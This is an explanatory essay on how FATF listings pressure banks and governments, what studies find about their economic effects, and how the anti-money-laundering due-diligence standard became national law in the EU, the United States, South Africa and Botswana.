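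Suppose a bank in London has a customer in a newly black-listed country. The bank must ask for more documents and watch payments more closely, which takes more staff time. It may pass on these costs, delay payments or decide that the account is no longer worth keeping. The customer's business suffers although it has done nothing wrong, and the customer can complain to its own government, the only one able to get the country off the list. Banks' ordinary concerns about cost and penalties can produce much of the pressure, so the FATF does not have to persuade each bank to punish the country.

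The same incentives can lead banks to cut off more customers than they need to. The FATF warns against dropping entire classes of customers, a practice known as de-risking, and asks governments not to disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or the money that migrants send home. It addresses these warnings mainly to governments. A bank that expects little profit and much trouble from a country may still leave, and in general no rule requires it to stay.

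### Support from other institutions

The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank recognise the FATF standard as one of twelve key standards and codes for financial and economic policy. Their Financial Sector Assessment Programme, which examines the health of a country's financial system, should always include accurate, current information on the country's defences against money laundering. The assessment can include the key findings of an FATF evaluation if the evaluation is recent enough, so a finance ministry may have to discuss with the IMF the same gaps that the FATF found.

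The IMF and World Bank can also conduct evaluations themselves. The IMF led the evaluation of Austria, according to the FATF's (2026) account of its February plenary. Their involvement gives the FATF extra specialists and makes it harder to dismiss the standard as a private project of its members, although both institutions also give the largest economies the most votes.

The UN Security Council adds political authority to the FATF Recommendations. It urged states to implement them in 2005 and again in Resolutions 2253 (2015) and 2462 (2019). These appeals are not binding, but some of the Council's individual measures are. Resolution 2270 (2016) required states to close North Korean bank branches and end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, subject to limited exceptions. The FATF's call for the same countermeasures therefore repeats a legal duty states already have, and its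 evaluations give them another reason to fulfil it.

The European Union goes further than the FATF asks. The European Commission keeps its own list of high-risk countries outside the EU, and banks in member states must apply enhanced due diligence to business involving them. The Commission largely follows the FATF and normally includes both grey-listed and black-listed countries. A grey listing, for which the FATF itself calls for no extra checks, can therefore lead to mandatory checks by every bank in the EU. Bulgaria avoided this during its three years on the grey list because the EU list covers only non-member countries.

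The Commission does not follow the FATF automatically, and the EU's governments and Parliament can block its choices. In 2019 the Commission proposed a longer list that included Saudi Arabia and four US territories, and the member states rejected it unanimously. Putting a country on a list that has consequences for banks is also a diplomatic act, and governments are more willing to name a small country than an important partner.

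### Russia's suspension

The FATF can exclude its members from its work, a power it does not have over other countries. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the FATF barred Russia from leadership roles and from decisions on standards, evaluations and membership. In February 2023 it suspended Russia's membership because it considered the war contrary to its core principles. The suspension was still in place in June 2026, according to the FATF.

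Russia no longer has a say in the standard, but it still has most of its commitments, including implementing the Recommendations and paying its share of the FATF's budget. It also remains a member of the Eurasian regional body. Russian authorities continue to use the FATF's work. For example, the Bank of Russia has posted the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), its grey-list statement from June of that year, on its website.

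Russia's suspension does not trigger Recommendation 19, so it does not require foreign banks to check Russian customers more carefully. The FATF would have to black-list Russia to impose that requirement. Ukraine has repeatedly asked it to do so, but Russia is on neither the black list nor the grey list. The listing process usually begins with failings in a country's financial controls, and invading another country is not one of the criteria. A member could still nominate Russia for the plenary to consider, but a listing would need a consensus that includes China and India. Many governments have imposed severe financial sanctions on Russia since 2022 under their own laws, and banks in those countries must obey them whatever the FATF decides.

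## Does the pressure make governments change their laws?

Governments usually tighten their laws after the FATF lists them. Researchers broadly agree on this, but they disagree about whether a listing costs the country any money. In the usual account, a listing makes foreign banks pull back, which hurts the economy and pushes parliament to pass the missing law. Fear of that harm can also lead a government to reform, even if the harm never happens. If the government reforms in time to stay off the list, it never learns what a listing would have cost.

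### Laws against terrorist financing

The most detailed evidence on legislation concerns terrorist financing. A strong law makes it an offence to give a terrorist money, whether the money pays for an attack or for living expenses. In September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to create such an offence in Resolution 1373. The order was legally binding, but many of the laws that followed had large gaps.

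In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse concludes that FATF listing significantly increased the number of states that criminalise terrorist financing. In a talk on her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), she said that about 20 countries had a strong law in 2009, the year before the FATF published the first of its present lists, and that more than 100 had one some six years later.

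Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted such a law. After five years, almost every listed country had one, while an unlisted country had only about a 25 per cent chance of having one. She also describes listed countries as eight times more likely to adopt a strong law, presumably meaning that their rate of adoption at any given time was eight times as high. If 75 per cent of unlisted countries still lack the law after five years, an eightfold rate would leave 0.75 to the power of eight, or about 10 per cent, of listed countries without it.

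The FATF does not list countries at random, so this comparison is not an experiment. In 2009, none of the countries it later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20 per cent of the others. The listed countries therefore had more to do. They had also promised to carry out an action plan, which suggests that some of them were already willing to act. The comparison can also understate the lists' effect, because a government that passes a law for fear of being listed, and then avoids listing, counts as an unlisted country that reformed.

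Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss easily. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, took longer to adopt comprehensive laws than some listed countries. The timing is also consistent with the lists having an effect. A binding Security Council order had produced about 20 strong laws in eight years, and the number rose by more than 80 in the six years after the new lists began.

Listing cannot explain the spread of the whole standard, though. According to Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Launderings Costs*, 96 per cent of states are compliant or largely compliant with the FATF's requirement to make money laundering a crime. Many of these states have never been on a list. (Nershi also describes weak enforcement of customer due diligence, so these figures do not tell us whether banks obey the laws.)

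### Fear of a listing in small states

Interviews with officials help explain why governments act. Jason Sharman, a political scientist who has studied money-laundering rules in small and developing states, quotes an official who compared the prospect of a blacklisting to "a gun to the head". According to Sharman, blacklisting first damages a state's reputation by marking it as a bad actor.

A small state with a large offshore banking business has particular reason to worry about losing foreign banks. It may depend on a few that earn little there and could leave without much loss. Morse mentions that Vanuatu and Nauru, two Pacific island states, each had a period when no foreign bank would do business with it.

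Nauru also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a list. It reluctantly changed its laws after the FATF listed it under an earlier procedure, but the United States had also imposed an embargo on it. Most listed countries face no such embargo. Under that earlier procedure, some governments complied, others complied only partly, and a few ignored the FATF.

In larger economies, the pressure often came through domestic firms. Morse found that foreign lending to the Philippines changed little when the FATF first put the country on its grey list, but dropped sharply when it later threatened to move the country to a more serious list. Companies that handle money sent home by Filipinos abroad then lobbied for reform. Türkiye moved slowly until the FATF threatened to suspend its membership, so pressure from foreign banks alone can't explain its reform.

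Interviews are good evidence of what officials feared, but not of what would have happened if they had refused. Officials may also exaggerate the pressure, since a minister can help an unpopular bill pass by telling parliament that foreigners have left no choice.

A government under pressure can also pass a law and do little with it. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, cites Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

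### Morse's estimate and its replication

Morse argues that the pressure works through banks, which use the list to judge which countries are risky and then lend less to the listed ones or check their customers more closely. She tested this with quarterly figures that the Bank for International Settlements collects from banks in the main financial centres. She found that cross-border bank liabilities, roughly what international banks lend to a country, were about 14 per cent lower when a country was on the list.

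Devin Case-Ruchala and Mark Nance, also political scientists, reran her analysis in 2024. They first reproduced her result. The coefficient on listing was -0.157, and because the model uses logarithms, this corresponds to a fall of about 14.5 per cent. (Reading the coefficient directly as a percentage gives nearly 16, which probably explains why some authors quote a higher figure for the same study.)

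They then looked at which countries the result came from. Morse's model controls for seven economic conditions, including inflation, government debt and economic growth, to avoid attributing the effects of an ordinary recession to the list. If a country had not published one of the seven figures for a quarter, the model dropped that quarter. This reduced the observations from 3,288 to 656 and left only ten of the 47 listed countries. For some of those ten, the remaining data covered only quarters when the country was on the list, so there were no quarters off the list to compare them with.

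When Case-Ruchala and Nance removed the seven controls but kept the same 656 observations, the coefficient hardly changed, at -0.148, so the controls made little difference in that sample. Removing them also let the researchers restore most of the missing countries, which raised the sample to 2,680 observations. The coefficient then shrank to -0.029, equivalent to a fall of less than 3 per cent, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they instead kept the controls and filled the gaps with statistical estimates, the coefficient was slightly positive, at 0.047, and again not significant.

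This is a serious problem for Morse's figure, because a general effect of listing should not depend on ten countries with unusually complete statistics. However, the larger sample leaves out the controls, which made no difference among the 656 observations but might have mattered among the other 2,000.

The method was also a problem, because the FATF lists countries at different times and a standard model partly compares newly listed countries with those already on the list. If the effect of listing grows or fades with time, this can give a misleading average. Case-Ruchala and Nance therefore used a newer method, which compares each group of countries listed at the same time with countries that were never listed, and then averages the results. They extended the data to 2020 and also looked at portfolio investment, foreign direct investment and World Bank aid. They found no significant effect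 on any of them.

The new method gave an estimate of about -0.10 for quarterly bank liabilities, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from -0.43 to 0.23. That is a range from a 35 per cent fall to a 26 per cent rise, and Morse's 14 per cent is well inside it. The estimate was positive on yearly data. Most groups of countries listed at the same time were very small, and the authors are cautious about drawing causal conclusions. They show that the evidence for a large, general loss of bank lending is weak, but they do not rule out a loss.

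### Two estimates of capital inflows

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) measured the new money entering 81 countries each quarter. Most were emerging or developing economies, and the FATF had listed 28 of them at some point between 2000 and 2017. They found that inflows were lower by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP around the time of a listing. Foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by 3 to 4 per cent of quarterly GDP.

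That is a very large effect, similar to the falls that were common among countries caught up in the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. The estimate also depended on how many quarters Kida and Paetzold counted as the event. Their main estimate covers three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. With one quarter on either side, the estimate was 4.8 per cent, and with four it was 8.2 per cent. Only about 0.7 per cent of their observations fell within an event period, so a few bad quarters in a few countries could affect the result. However, it changed little when they resampled the data to give listings more weight.

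In a simpler comparison of inflows before and after a listing, Kida and Paetzold found a sharp drop followed by a recovery. They suggest that investors overreacted at first and then adjusted as they learned more. Some money may also have moved into informal channels, but they judge the amount too small to explain most of the fall.

Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF had grey-listed, and found smaller losses. Bank and capital inflows were lower by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or 325 to 650 million dollars a quarter for a country that produces 100 billion dollars a year.

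Both papers use machine learning to choose controls from a long list of economic variables (2,842 in the IMF paper). The method finds the variables that help predict either a country's inflows or its listing, and holds them constant. This gives researchers less freedom to pick controls that produce the answer they want.

Lagarda and Verastegui added a test based on timing. For each listed country, they fitted one line through its inflows in the quarters before the FATF published its decision and another through those from the decision onwards. The gap between the two lines in the quarter of the listing is the estimated effect of the announcement. Bank inflows dropped by 1.25 per cent of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by 1.43 per cent. When they randomly assigned countries to other FATF publication dates 500 times, the estimated jumps were close to zero.

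When countries left the list, inflows regained 40 to 70 per cent of the loss. The recovery may be incomplete because a bank that has closed its accounts with partners in a country must negotiate and check everything again before it can return. The fall in inflows was about twice as large in emerging and developing economies as in advanced ones.

Other parts of the paper are less reliable. The effect on bank inflows became significant only with controls, including US interest rates. But the model already allowed for anything that affected all countries in the same quarter, as US interest rates do, so it is unclear why adding them should matter. Countries with incomplete data may have dropped out when the controls were added, as happened in Morse's study. The results for money leaving the country are even less reliable. One table gives the main estimate for bank outflows as a rise and another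 as a fall, and neither is statistically significant.

### Why the studies disagree

Comparing what the studies measured resolves some of the disagreement between them. The table includes a study by Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016). According to Kida and Paetzold, it counted payments through SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international transfers.

| Study | Period | Measure | Estimated effect of listing |
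|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | 2010–2015 | Bank liabilities | 14 per cent lower |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance, larger sample | 2010–2015 | Bank liabilities | 3 per cent lower, not significant |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance, newer method | 2010–2020 | Bank liabilities (quarterly) | 9 per cent lower, not significant |
| Collin, Cook and Soramaki | 2004–2014 | Number of payments received | 7 to 10 per cent lower |
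| Kida and Paetzold | 2000–2017 | Capital inflows | 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP lower |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 2000–2024 | Bank and capital inflows | 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP lower |

Bank liabilities are a stock, the total owed at one moment, while inflows are the money that arrives during a quarter. Suppose a country produces 100 billion dollars a year and owes foreign banks 20 billion. If bank inflows fall by 2 per cent of quarterly GDP, the country receives half a billion dollars less that quarter, which is only 2.5 per cent of what it owes. A researcher looking at the stock could easily miss this. If the fall lasted a year, the stock would be about 10 per cent smaller, still well inside the wide interval that Case-Ruchala and Nance found with the newer method. Their result and the bank's estimate of lower inflows can therefore both be right.

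A study's estimate of the harm also depends on which countries it includes. Countries with poor statistics are more likely to drop out of a study with many control variables. Leaving them out will exaggerate the average harm if they do little business with foreign banks anyway, but understate it if they are the poorest countries and the most dependent on one or two foreign banks.

The harm may also begin before a listing, because an evaluation takes well over a year and banks may hear bad news before the FATF announces anything. A study that compares the quarters just before and just after the listing would miss any earlier losses. Counting the earlier quarters as part of the event would include those losses, but it may also include the effects of a recession or political crisis that had nothing to do with the FATF.

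The lists have changed too. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study for a conference of the Central Bank of The Bahamas, found significant negative correlations between greylisting and several economic and financial variables, mainly between 2008 and 2015. In a later phase, some correlations were positive, for instance with the value of publicly traded companies. The study suggests a possible reason: from February 2016, the FATF added only countries that had committed to a plan and a timetable, and described them more positively. Morse's data end in 2015, so her estimate may describe a harsher period. Kida and Paetzold's data begin ten years before the present lists, so their results average over different procedures.

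The evidence favours a modest fall in inflows over no effect or a lasting collapse. Separate data on capital flows and payments point to less money or fewer payments coming in, and the result of the test around publication dates is hard to explain as coincidence. The average country probably loses some foreign money for a few quarters, and developing countries lose more than rich ones.

### Four explanations for reform

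If the financial loss is modest, it is less obvious why so many governments rush to change their laws. Researchers have offered at least four explanations.

Morse argues that governments change their laws because markets punish listed countries. Foreign banks make business harder for a listed country, and the country's own banks then ask their government for stricter regulation, which banks seldom do. If this is right, lending should fall after a listing, and the states that depend most on international banking should reform first. Morse found that these states reformed fastest, but they also have the most to fear from market punishment, so they would probably reform first even if it never came.

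Case-Ruchala and Nance also doubt that banks give the list as much attention as Morse supposes. They interviewed experts on how banks check customers, including people at companies that sell banks information about customers. A large bank may consult hundreds of lists, and commercial databases hold details on millions of individuals and companies, so a list of some twenty countries adds little. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, has a standard questionnaire of 107 questions for banks that want to do business with one another. Nine mention the FATF, but none asks about its lists.

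There were only about seven of these interviews, and companies that sell detailed customer data have a commercial reason to play down a free list of countries. The FATF's list also reaches banks indirectly, through the EU's list of high-risk countries, so an employee who sees the EU's list may be acting on the FATF's decision without knowing it.

Another explanation is that small governments may comply because they fear what large states will do, whatever private banks decide. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU control access to most of the world's important financial markets. This explanation fits Nauru well and would also explain why Germany could take its time. But if it were the main reason, governments should respond mainly when a large state singles them out. Most countries that strengthened their laws after a listing faced no embargo, and severe pressure from large states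 has not made Iran complete its action plan.

In his own work, Nance puts more weight on learning. Officials who evaluate one another's countries and revise the rules together may come to believe that money laundering is a problem worth solving, and copy laws that seem to work elsewhere. The FATF's early history supports this view. Its members at first rejected blacklists and did not try to enforce the Recommendations with one until 2000, eleven years after founding the organisation. A study of the Nordic countries' laws on freezing terrorists' assets likewise found that general attitudes, such as support for international co-operation, explained more of the change than the lists did.

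Learning through evaluations and meetings does not seem to be enough to spread reform, however. Morse's unlisted countries also took part in them, and after five years only about a quarter had a strong law on terrorist financing. The best argument for the learning explanation is that listing also gives officials more to learn from, since a listed country gets a detailed plan, regular reviews and often technical help. Morse's comparison can't separate the effect of this support from that of the threat.

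Case-Ruchala and Nance attribute governments' reforms to a "rational myth", the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan's term for a procedure that looks so technical and well designed that people assume without checking that it works. Because the FATF's evaluations and listings look like this, officials and bankers conclude that a listing must do serious damage, and governments reform to avoid being listed. Their reforms then seem to confirm that the threat was real. Case-Ruchala and Nance compare the FATF to OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. Other governments treat OPEC as able to set the world oil price, although the political scientist Jeff Colgan has found that it mostly cannot.

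This explanation predicts much of what researchers have observed: widespread fear, rapid legislation, little attention to results, and no clear financial loss. It is weakest on the last point. If inflows do fall by as much as Lagarda and Verastegui report, officials are exaggerating a real loss, and the belief is hardly a myth.

Governments can reasonably fear being listed even if the average loss is small, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. A finance minister who knows that Vanuatu and Nauru once lost their foreign banks may see a new law as a modest precaution, even if the typical listed country suffers only a few poor quarters. Case-Ruchala and Nance accept that the lists may hurt some countries badly without showing up in the average. Market punishment would explain why those governments change their laws, while others could be reacting to their example.

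## How a Recommendation becomes a duty in national law

A bank has no new duty until the national rules change, whatever persuades its government to reform. Customer due diligence became law in different ways in the European Union, the United States and South Africa. The EU has rewritten the FATF's text as its own law several times since 1991. The United States regulated its banks long before the FATF existed and adjusted its rules later. South Africa hurriedly amended existing statutes to avoid an FATF listing, but the FATF still listed it.

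### The European Union: directives, then a regulation

In June 1991, little more than a year after the FATF issued its first forty Recommendations, the European Union's member states adopted their first common law against money laundering, *Council Directive 91/308/EEC* (1991). A directive binds governments rather than firms, and each member state must pass its own statute to achieve the required result by a deadline. According to the European Commission (2004), this directive took particular account of the Recommendations and required member states to make their financial sectors identify customers.

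The directive changed the Recommendation's wording only slightly, from saying that banks "should be required to" identify their customers to saying that "Member States shall ensure that" they do. Both texts are addressed to governments, but a government that ignores the directive breaks EU law, and the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice. Inside the EU, the FATF's standard therefore becomes enforceable against states before it binds any bank. In July 2020 the Court ordered Romania to pay 3 million euros and Ireland 2 million for being late in carrying out the 2015 directive on money laundering.

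Later directives followed the FATF's revisions. The European Union (2001) cited the FATF's 1996 revision as an example of the trend towards covering crimes other than drug offences, and widened its law accordingly. In 2003 the FATF revised the Recommendations again, and the European Union (2005) replaced the 1991 directive with a new one that covered terrorist financing. Another directive in 2015 followed the 2012 revision. The EU took five years to follow the first of these revisions, two to follow the second and three to follow the third. Member states then had up to two more years to pass their own laws, so a revision could take five years or more to bind firms.

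In the last step, national law places the duty on private firms. Section 33 of Ireland's Criminal Justice (Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing) Act 2010 begins "A designated person shall apply", and designated persons include banks. A bank that fails to identify a customer commits an offence, for which an individual can go to prison for up to five years.

Leonardo Borlini and Francesco Montanaro, two legal scholars, call this process the "hardening" of FATF standards. Borlini and Montanaro, in *The Evolution of the EU Law Against Criminal Finance*, conclude that EU legislation has generally taken over the content of the Recommendations in full. They also see a cost. The FATF pursues one objective, while the EU must respect fundamental rights such as privacy and a fair trial whenever it legislates. Rules that raise no legal difficulty in a soft-law text can run into trouble once they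 are law. In November 2022, for example, the Court of Justice struck down an EU rule that opened registers of company owners to the general public, because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy. (The FATF had not asked for public registers, so the EU could lose this rule and still meet the standard.)

By 2024, the EU's legislators had concluded that directives worked badly for rules aimed at firms. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* identifies the main problem as a lack of direct applicability and three decades of "a fragmented approach along national lines". A bank with branches in ten member states had to follow ten statutes based on the same directive.

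The regulation will apply directly to firms, without a national statute, from 10 July 2027, or from July 2029 for football clubs and football agents. Article 19 begins "Obliged entities shall apply customer due diligence measures", using the EU's term for regulated firms. Some of the text comes almost unchanged from the FATF. Under Article 20, for example, a bank must take reasonable steps to verify the beneficial owner's identity until it is "satisfied that it knows who the beneficial owner is", a phrase also used in Recommendation 10.

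In other places the EU has gone further than the standard:

- A one-off transaction triggers due diligence at 10,000 euros instead of 15,000, and the EU can set a lower figure for risky sectors.
- The bank must check whether the customer or its owners are under financial sanctions as part of due diligence.
- Traders may not accept or make cash payments above 10,000 euros. The EU had previously made anyone who sold goods for such sums in cash a regulated firm, but found that traders understood the rules poorly and reported few suspicions.

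The regulation also applies to European banks' branches outside the EU. If a branch is in a country with weaker rules, the parent must make it follow the EU's requirements or equivalent ones. If local law does not allow this, the parent must take additional measures. If the home supervisor thinks those measures are not enough, it can order the group to end business relationships there or close the operation.

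National authorities still do much of the work. Governments may exempt small football clubs and some low-risk financial businesses if the Commission agrees, and national supervisors will still inspect most banks. A new EU authority in Frankfurt, AMLA, will directly supervise about forty of the riskiest financial groups from 2028. It also drafts the detailed technical rules. AMLA's *Preamble Recitals* (2026), which introduces the draft due diligence rules it put out for consultation in February, describes "common parameters" that firms would adjust to the risk of each customer.

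### The United States: a statute older than the standard

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, nineteen years before the G7 created the FATF. Legislators were worried about Americans hiding money in foreign accounts, so the act allowed the Treasury to make banks keep records and report large cash transactions. The Treasury set the reporting threshold at $10,000. Banks and civil-liberties groups challenged the law, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1974 in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*. In 1986 Congress made money laundering a federal crime.

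American officials therefore came to the first FATF meetings with nearly two decades of experience of record-keeping and reporting, and other founding members had experience of their own. The idea that a bank should find out who stands behind its customer owes much to Switzerland. In 1977, after a scandal at a branch of Credit Suisse, Swiss banks signed an agreement with the central bank that obliged them to identify the beneficial owners of accounts. The first Recommendations were largely a selection of rules that some members already had.

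The FATF's Recommendations then influenced American law in turn. In 1990 the FATF recommended that banks be "permitted or required" to report suspicions, and in 1996 it recommended that they be required to. In 1992 Congress gave the Treasury power to require such reports, and a single national reporting form followed in 1996. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, required the Treasury to set minimum standards for verifying customers' identities. Under the resulting rule of 2003, a bank must have a written programme that lets it form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer".

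That sentence serves the same purpose as Recommendation 10, but it covers only the customer, not the person who owns or controls the customer. The Treasury did not fill this gap until 2016, when it issued a regulation on company owners and cited the international standard among its reasons. The United States had supplied part of the original model for the FATF's standards, but 46 years after the Bank Secrecy Act it was amending its own law to catch up with them.

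### South Africa: a law written against a deadline

South Africa passed its Financial Intelligence Centre Act in 2001, two years before it joined the FATF. The act required banks to establish and verify a client's identity. An amendment that took effect in 2017 let banks match their checks to the risk, as the FATF's 2012 text recommends, and required them to find the human owners of corporate clients. South African law therefore included a recognisable version of Recommendation 10 when the evaluators arrived in late 2019.

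The assessors nevertheless found many problems in South Africa. The IMF led the evaluation, and the FATF adopted the report at its June 2021 plenary and published it that October. South Africa had poor ratings on 20 of the 40 Recommendations, the minimum for referral to the review group. None of its eleven effectiveness ratings was better than moderate.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2019 | Evaluators visit South Africa |
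| October 2021 | The FATF publishes the report, and the observation year begins |
| August 2022 | The government introduces its amending bill |
| December 2022 | The president signs the act, and most of it takes effect |
| 24 February 2023 | The FATF puts South Africa on the grey list with a plan of 22 actions |
| June 2025 | The FATF finds the plan substantially complete |
| July 2025 | An FATF team visits to check |
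| 24 October 2025 | The FATF removes South Africa from the list |

The General Laws (Anti-Money Laundering and Combating Terrorism Financing) Amendment Act of 2022 changed five statutes at once, including those on companies, trusts and non-profit organisations. It required companies to file the names of their beneficial owners with a public registrar, and trustees to do the same with the courts' administration. For banks, it widened the definition of a beneficial owner. It also replaced "foreign prominent public official" with the FATF's own term, "foreign politically exposed person". The two terms meant much the same, but the change let an assessor compare the act and the Recommendation line by line.

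The act came about two months after the observation year ended. Like most action plans, South Africa's mainly required results, such as penalties for companies that gave false ownership details. The last two items, which South Africa completed in 2025, were sustained increases in investigations and prosecutions of complex money laundering and of terrorist financing. Parliament passed the bill in four months, while the police, prosecutors and supervisors took more than two years to complete the plan.

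### What the statute adds

The same duty has a different grammatical subject at each stage:

| Text | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation 10 | Countries | Require financial institutions to carry out due diligence |
| EU directive of 1991 | Member states | Ensure that financial institutions identify customers |
| Irish act of 2010 | The firm | Apply the listed measures |
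| EU regulation of 2024 | The firm | Apply due diligence measures |
| US rule of 2003 | The bank | Run a written identification programme |
| South African act, as amended | The firm | Establish and verify the client's identity |

Once national law places the duty on a bank, a supervisor can demand the bank's files and a court can hear the case. The bank may dispute the facts or the meaning of the statute, but it is no defence that the FATF's standard is voluntary, because the bank is accused of breaking the statute. The law may also shift the burden of proof to the bank. Under Article 20 of the EU regulation, a bank must be able to show its supervisor at any time that its checks suit the risk, so a bank that made sensible checks but kept no record of its reasoning would struggle to show this.

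Penalties can be very large. In October 2024 the American arm of TD Bank, a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to violating the Bank Secrecy Act and conspiring to launder money, and agreed to pay about 3 billion dollars. Its software had left 92 per cent of its transactions by value unmonitored for six years. One group of launderers had moved more than 470 million dollars through its branches and given employees gift cards worth over 57,000 dollars. American authorities also capped the size of TD's retail business in the United States. South African law, by contrast, caps an administrative fine on a firm at 50 million rand, which was under 3 million dollars in 2024.

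A statute also gives those it affects rights that the Recommendation does not. A bank can appeal against a fine. If a bank refuses a customer after an automated check, the EU regulation lets the customer ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, unless the decision concerns a report of suspicion. A lawyer can argue that the duty violates the constitution, and sometimes wins.

### Rich members that decline

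This all depends on the legislature being willing to act, and the United States has been the most conspicuous exception. In 2016 the FATF rated it non-compliant on the three Recommendations that cover lawyers, accountants, estate agents and similar trades, and on Recommendation 24, which covers company ownership.

American lawyers have to report large cash payments, as other businesses do, but they have no general duty to carry out due diligence on clients or report suspicious ones. The American Bar Association has long opposed such a duty, arguing that lawyers owe their clients confidentiality and that state courts should regulate the profession. In 2022 the House of Representatives passed the ENABLERS Act as part of its annual defence bill. The proposal would have let the Treasury regulate several of these trades, but the Senate left it out.

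The same objection has arisen outside the United States. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down parts of a law that extended the money-laundering rules to lawyers, because those provisions gave the state too much access to confidential files. The EU's regulation covers lawyers who take part in financial or corporate transactions, but exempts them from reporting what they learn while defending a client or establishing the client's legal position. The exemption does not apply if the lawyer knows that the client wants the advice in order to launder money.

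In August 2024 the Treasury adopted a rule requiring many investment advisers, who manage very large sums for funds and wealthy families, to set up anti-money-laundering programmes and report suspicious activity from January 2026. It then postponed the rule to January 2028 and said that it would reconsider the content. Some advisers belong to banking groups and already follow the banks' rules, but the others have at least two more years without these requirements.

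The United States reversed itself more sharply on company ownership. In January 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury. Reporting began in January 2024, and that March the FATF raised the American rating on Recommendation 24 from non-compliant to largely compliant because of the new requirement. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state still had to file, and they were a small fraction of the 32 million companies the Treasury had expected to report.

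At the start of 2026, American law placed no general due-diligence duty on lawyers and none yet on independent investment advisers. Most American companies did not have to tell the government who owned them, though banks still had to ask their company customers for this information.

The United States was never close to being put on the grey list under the previous round's rules. In 2016 it had poor ratings on about ten Recommendations, half the number needed to send it to the review group. That test counts every Recommendation equally, so a country with strong banking laws can leave whole professions unregulated without failing it. Foreign banks also have little reason to avoid American customers because of the FATF, since they need access to dollars.

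Size is not the only explanation, since Australia, a much smaller economy, also delayed. It promised for most of two decades to regulate lawyers, accountants and estate agents. Its parliament did so only in November 2024, as its next evaluation approached, with effect from July 2026. A rich country with a good reputation can apparently tolerate a bad rating for a long time. The costs of regulation fall on well-organised domestic professions, whose members are often well placed to lobby the ministers who would have to impose it.

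### Hurried drafting in Botswana

Botswana had no such freedom. In 2007, the World Bank found that the country at least largely met nine of the forty Recommendations. In 2017, assessors from the regional body, using a revised standard and a new method, found that it met only two to that level. *Building Legislative Frameworks* (Mokgothu, 2020) recounts that parliament responded by passing more than 20 acts in a single meeting in 2018, on subjects ranging from banking and drug trafficking to chemical and nuclear weapons.

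The ratings improved quickly:

| Rating | 2007 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Largely compliant | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| Partially compliant | 13 | 14 | 17 |
| Non-compliant | 17 | 23 | 3 |
| Not applicable | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mokgothu thinks this speed produces bad law. A legislative drafter should understand the problem, then study the existing law, design a solution, write it and test it. A drafter with a few months and twenty bills will tend to copy foreign provisions instead, without checking whether local institutions can apply them or whether they contradict older acts. Parliament also has too little time to read the bills it passes. In Mokgothu's view, the Recommendations are so detailed that they amount to drafting instructions, and the FATF should stop rating technical compliance altogether and judge countries only by results.

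The evidence that Botswana rushed its laws is clearer than the evidence that the rush did harm. Mokgothu does not identify a provision there that a court refused to apply or a bank could not follow. The best evidence of poor drafting is that the president announced further amendments in 2019, including to the Financial Intelligence Act, because the previous year's laws still left gaps. But a country may reasonably pass an imperfect law and correct it later, especially when the alternative is staying on the grey list longer.

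Botswana left the list in October 2021, but the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime article *Criminal justice authorities already making efforts to prepare for the next round* describes officials still working to strengthen the system before the next evaluation. FATF's *Botswana's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2022) raised three more ratings but kept the country in enhanced follow-up, the closer form of monitoring.

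The proposal to rate only results would give drafters more freedom. But it would remove the part of an evaluation that a small country can most easily improve or dispute, and leave the country with the ratings that depend most on the assessors' judgement.

Australia is a useful comparison because it had time and plenty of drafters. Mokgothu cites Christopher Michaelsen and Doron Goldbarsht, who counted more than 55 new federal anti-terrorism statutes since 2001, some with overlapping or contradictory provisions. They worry that ministers use international commitments to present parliament with a finished text that it merely approves. But many of those statutes had little to do with the FATF, and Australia took a long time to regulate its lawyers. The FATF's influence on a parliament seems to depend heavily on whether the government wanted the law anyway.

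South Africa's bill met more resistance. The first version would have required every non-profit organisation to register. The process took only four months, but charities objected during the hearings, and parliament limited the duty to organisations that work abroad or send money there.

### Laws against charities and opponents

Some governments want a stricter law than the FATF does, for their own reasons. *FATF standards used to target political opponents, says report* (2024), the Royal United Services Institute's notice about one of its studies, describes governments that bring false charges to freeze their opponents' bank accounts and obtain financial information about non-profits. Stephen Reimer, an associate fellow of the institute, later examined the problem for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law.

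The FATF can serve as an excuse for laws on civil-society groups. *The FATF's Long Shadow Over Civic Space* (Reimer, 2026) reports that the Slovak government presented a law on non-profit organisations as a way to fulfil the FATF's recommendations. In Republika Srpska, one of Bosnia and Herzegovina's two entities, supporters of a register for foreign-funded groups also cited the fight against money laundering. Civil-society groups wrote to the regional body in 2023 to protest that the bill went beyond the international standard. The assembly adopted the bill in February 2025.

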